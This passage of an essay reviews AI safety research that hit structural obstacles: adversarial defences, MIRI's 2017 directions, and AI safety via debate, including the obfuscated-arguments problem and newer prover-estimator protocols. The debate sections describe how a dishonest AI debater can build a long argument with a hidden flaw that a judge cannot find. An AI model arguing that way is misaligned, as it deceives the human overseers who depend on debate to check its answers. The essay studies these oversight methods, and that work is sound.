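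Later work limits the scope of this explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained on images by methods other than supervised classification, so they may be shortcuts specific to that training rather than generally useful features of images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out adversarial examples that do not use these features directly and calls them bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy because a retrained network might not have the same blind spots but would probably learn the same predictive features.

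Two lines of defence have held up better than the rest. Adversarial training changes what the network is trained to do:

ordinary training: minimize the average loss on x

adversarial training: minimize the average of the largest loss on x + δ, over all allowed changes δ

Developers can only approximate the largest loss, so adversarial training gives no guarantee. Certified defences provide one by proving that no change up to a certain size can alter the answer. For a classifier that adds up weighted pixel values, the proof takes one multiplication. If the absolute weights sum to 40 and no pixel may change by more than 0.01, the total can move by at most 0.4, so an image whose total is 0.5 above the threshold will keep its classification. Proofs for deep networks are harder and usually cover only small changes.

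Both approaches tend to reduce accuracy on unaltered images, as one would expect if they stop the network from using features that do predict the label. They also protect only against the kinds of change that the developer specified. The gap was structural because refining training for ordinary accuracy could not close it, and these methods narrowed it by changing the loss or requiring a proof.

### MIRI's 2017 research directions

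The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, had worked since 2014 mainly on mathematical questions about how an AI system could reason about a world that contains it. MIRI (2017) announced that it would also explore new directions. Nate Soares (2018) described the aims of these new directions in *2018 Update*. MIRI wanted a new foundation for optimization that could do what gradient descent does for machine learning, but with results that people could understand and direct. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software.

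Soares, then MIRI's executive director, was optimistic and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". But he acknowledged that the case for progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with little support from concrete demonstrations. MIRI kept the technical details private, so outsiders could not check the arguments or the demonstrations.

In December 2019 MIRI said that it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others turned to different experiments. MIRI's older mathematical research continued.

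Nobody showed that MIRI's approach could not work. Soares did not know whether the fault lay in how MIRI had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and several people at MIRI still had some hope for the theory. MIRI stopped in large part because the work was slow. It expected advanced AI to arrive before work at that pace could matter, and the time might be better spent on something else. That is a sound reason to stop even if the approach would eventually have succeeded. But other researchers can learn little from the outcome, because they don't know which step failed, only that a capable team lost hope after almost four years.

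MIRI changed course again in its 2024 strategy, making public communication and policy its top priority while still supporting some technical research. MIRI said it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt development of the most advanced AI. This judgement was about the whole field, and the failure of the 2017 directions does not by itself support it.

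### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge answers too complicated for them to check directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer. One breaks its case into smaller claims, the other disputes one of them, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. If every claim rests on ten others and the argument goes six levels deep, there are a million claims at the bottom, but the judge has to check only one.

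The procedure works in theory if the debaters have unlimited computing power, because an honest debater can then always find the false claim. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials in which people played both roles on physics questions. At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or ambiguous, so the researchers changed the rules. One change let the honest side question a copy of its opponent that did not know which part of the argument was in dispute. A debater who shifted the meaning of an earlier statement would then be caught in a contradiction. Debaters also had to give up a little of their score to choose where the debate went next, which stopped them from going in circles.

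None of these changes solved the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know must contain a mistake, but neither can locate it. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes that nobody has found. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, and supports this by claiming that it has none below some value X and none above X. The honest debater can prove that at least one of the supporting claims is false, but identifying the false one at every level of the argument would require factoring the number.

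The judge cannot simply reject arguments of this form, because honest arguments may also be long and depend on every step. Checking a small sample of steps rarely distinguishes the two, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct. If an argument has a million steps and one mistake, a judge who checks 100 steps at random will find the mistake in one debate out of 10,000 on average.

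Barnes and Christiano concluded that the original hope had been too optimistic. With debaters of limited power, a judge could trust only arguments small enough to check in full, or robust enough that a few mistakes would not overturn them. Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier. The experiments added evidence that people could create this problem in arguments about ordinary physics, not only in ones about prime numbers.

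### New rules for debate

In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published one way around the problem, which makes the debaters write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead removed the need to find the mistake. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to choose a claim where Bob's estimate is wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues from that claim. Alice earns points for correctly predicting how Bob's estimates conflict with each other or, at the end, with the human judge.

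If Alice hides one false claim among ten and neither she nor Bob knows which one it is, Bob can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the mistake among ten more claims in the next round, his estimate is off by about 0.01, so Alice gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she cannot find herself.

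But this also lets Bob cast doubt on good arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable, which they define with a number ρ. If the probability of misjudging each smaller claim is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε.

| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| Majority of three pieces of evidence, all of them true | 1.5 |
| Majority of studies, two-thirds of them favourable | 4 |
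| Majority of 99 studies, 50 of them favourable | 50 |
| Proof in which all 100 steps must be true | 100 |

Alice must also be able to answer every smaller claim correctly. If both conditions hold, an honest Alice can expect a score of at least (1/ρ)^(d + 1), where d is the number of times the argument divides. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is about 1 in 4,000, and for the 100-step proof it is one in a trillion. A small expected score is enough for the theorem, because Bob can push a dishonest Alice's average score below any chosen level, but the smaller it is, the more debates it takes to learn anything from the scores. If an argument is unstable, the honest side may lose, and the protocol then rejects a true conclusion but still does not reward false ones.

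The theorem's proof establishes that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody could run the construction it uses, because that construction needs the right answers. The bound on Bob's size also contains a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of claims in each division. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that ordinary training would find a good enough Bob, but whether it would is an empirical question.

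They also had to correct the theorem. The first version defined stability by the chance of each claim given the earlier ones. In a revision dated July 2026, they explain that this was an error and use the separate chance of each claim instead.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post summarizing the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but that they do not know how often this happens in practice. Barnes replied that the technical work was impressive but that the protocol does not solve the examples that prompted the original warning. Many of those examples are unstable because they depend on every step being right. Barnes would also like a protocol to recognize long arguments in which the debaters could easily find a flaw if there were one, as a mathematician can with a familiar kind of proof.

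*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the rules again. Bob can now either show that Alice's argument is too unstable, in which case she loses, or choose a claim to pursue. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the studies support her, when fewer than half do. At least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable must then be misreported, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at random. Over five levels, his chance of catching her is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates give a 95% chance of catching her at least once. With 99 studies at each level, checking everything would take 9.5 billion judgements.

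This version covers the same stable problems, but its guarantee holds for each question, not only on average, and honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can ask for human verdicts but assumes nothing about how people reach them. Further changes to the rules would therefore not extend debate to unstable arguments. Researchers would have to add an assumption about human judgement, which is a clearer next step than the 2020 result gave them.

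Experiments with debate have also continued. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped people revise mistaken first answers but did not help weaker AI judges do so. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate did help weak AI judges label a stronger model's answers as good or bad. The tasks differ, so both results may be right. Neither would show that a judge can withstand an obfuscated argument, since average accuracy can improve while the judge still gets rare hard cases wrong. Irving has said that most experiments since 2018 were too underpowered to detect the problem, and Barnes would rather see a few demanding debates with well-trained judges than many shallow ones.

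### The four cases compared

The dates in the table run from the start of the work to the first clear public account of the problem. The starting dates are somewhat arbitrary.

| Case | What researchers refined | What exposed the problem | Was the gap structural? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, 2013–2018 | How clear the maps looked | Some maps barely changed when the network was random | Yes, for complete and linear methods used to predict a model's response to changes | Routine randomization tests, and direct queries for narrow questions |
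| Adversarial defences, 2013–2018 | Accuracy on existing tests | Tests designed for each defence | Partly, for training on ordinary accuracy | Adversarial training and certified defences, while the cycle continued elsewhere |
| MIRI's new directions, 2017–2020 | A new foundation for optimization | Slow progress against an expected deadline | Unknown | MIRI moved most of the effort elsewhere, and turned to policy in 2024 |
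| Debate, 2018–2020 | Rules against evasion and ambiguity | Arguments with a flaw neither side could find | Yes, for long unstable arguments between debaters of limited power | New protocols in 2025 and 2026 for stable arguments |

Debate provides the strongest reason not to abandon an approach because of a structural gap. Making the debaters more precise could not have solved the 2020 problem, but giving Bob a different role solved part of it. Adversarial training is similar. In both cases, someone had first described the obstacle precisely enough to show which assumption to change, which MIRI's public account does not do.

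### Signs that were available early

In saliency-map research, the sign of a structural gap was that nobody had specified what result would count as failure. The test Adebayo and colleagues ran needed only a network with random weights, which every team already had at the start of training. Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi had given a more specific warning in 2016, when they showed that some of these maps hardly depended on which neuron they were meant to explain.

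Developers of adversarial defences could see that the previous year's defences had failed when others tested them. A developer who knew that seven of nine recent defences had failed had good reason to expect the tenth to fail too. MIRI gave its own warning in 2018 when it admitted how weak its demonstrations were. The theorem behind debate assumed unlimited computing power, so it was natural to ask early on what would happen without it.

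Researchers recognised structural gaps faster when someone looked for a proof. They needed about a year to show that the loss for contrast-consistent search does not favour truth, and the proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's values came before most of today's reward models. The SAE team needed to compare its method with a simple probe, which it could have done sooner. These checks all take little effort, and none required knowing in advance that the method would fall short.

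### The methods nobody remembers

These four cases do not show that early warning signs usually mean failure. They are well known because researchers worked on them for years and wrote about what went wrong. A method that someone dropped after two bad weeks leaves no such account, even if it would have worked.

Suppose 40 methods each show an early warning sign, and 20 of them have a structural gap while the other 20 are sound. Researchers immediately drop ten of each. The remaining ten flawed methods fail after years of work, and the remaining ten sound ones succeed. Someone who later studies the ten famous failures finds a warning sign in every one and may conclude that such signs are reliable, although every method that succeeded had one too. The study also omits the ten sound methods that researchers dropped.

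If everyone had stopped working on debate in 2020, the obfuscated-arguments problem would now look like the reason it was doomed, and nobody would know about the protocols that partly avoid the problem. MIRI's research directions might contain a similar missed opportunity, but outsiders can't judge that without the unpublished details.

A fairer sample would start from a list made before anyone knew the outcomes. The 2018 study of nine defences did this on a small scale by taking its cases from one conference. Someone could do the same for alignment by listing every method proposed at a workshop, including those soon abandoned, and working on a few of the abandoned ones for another month.
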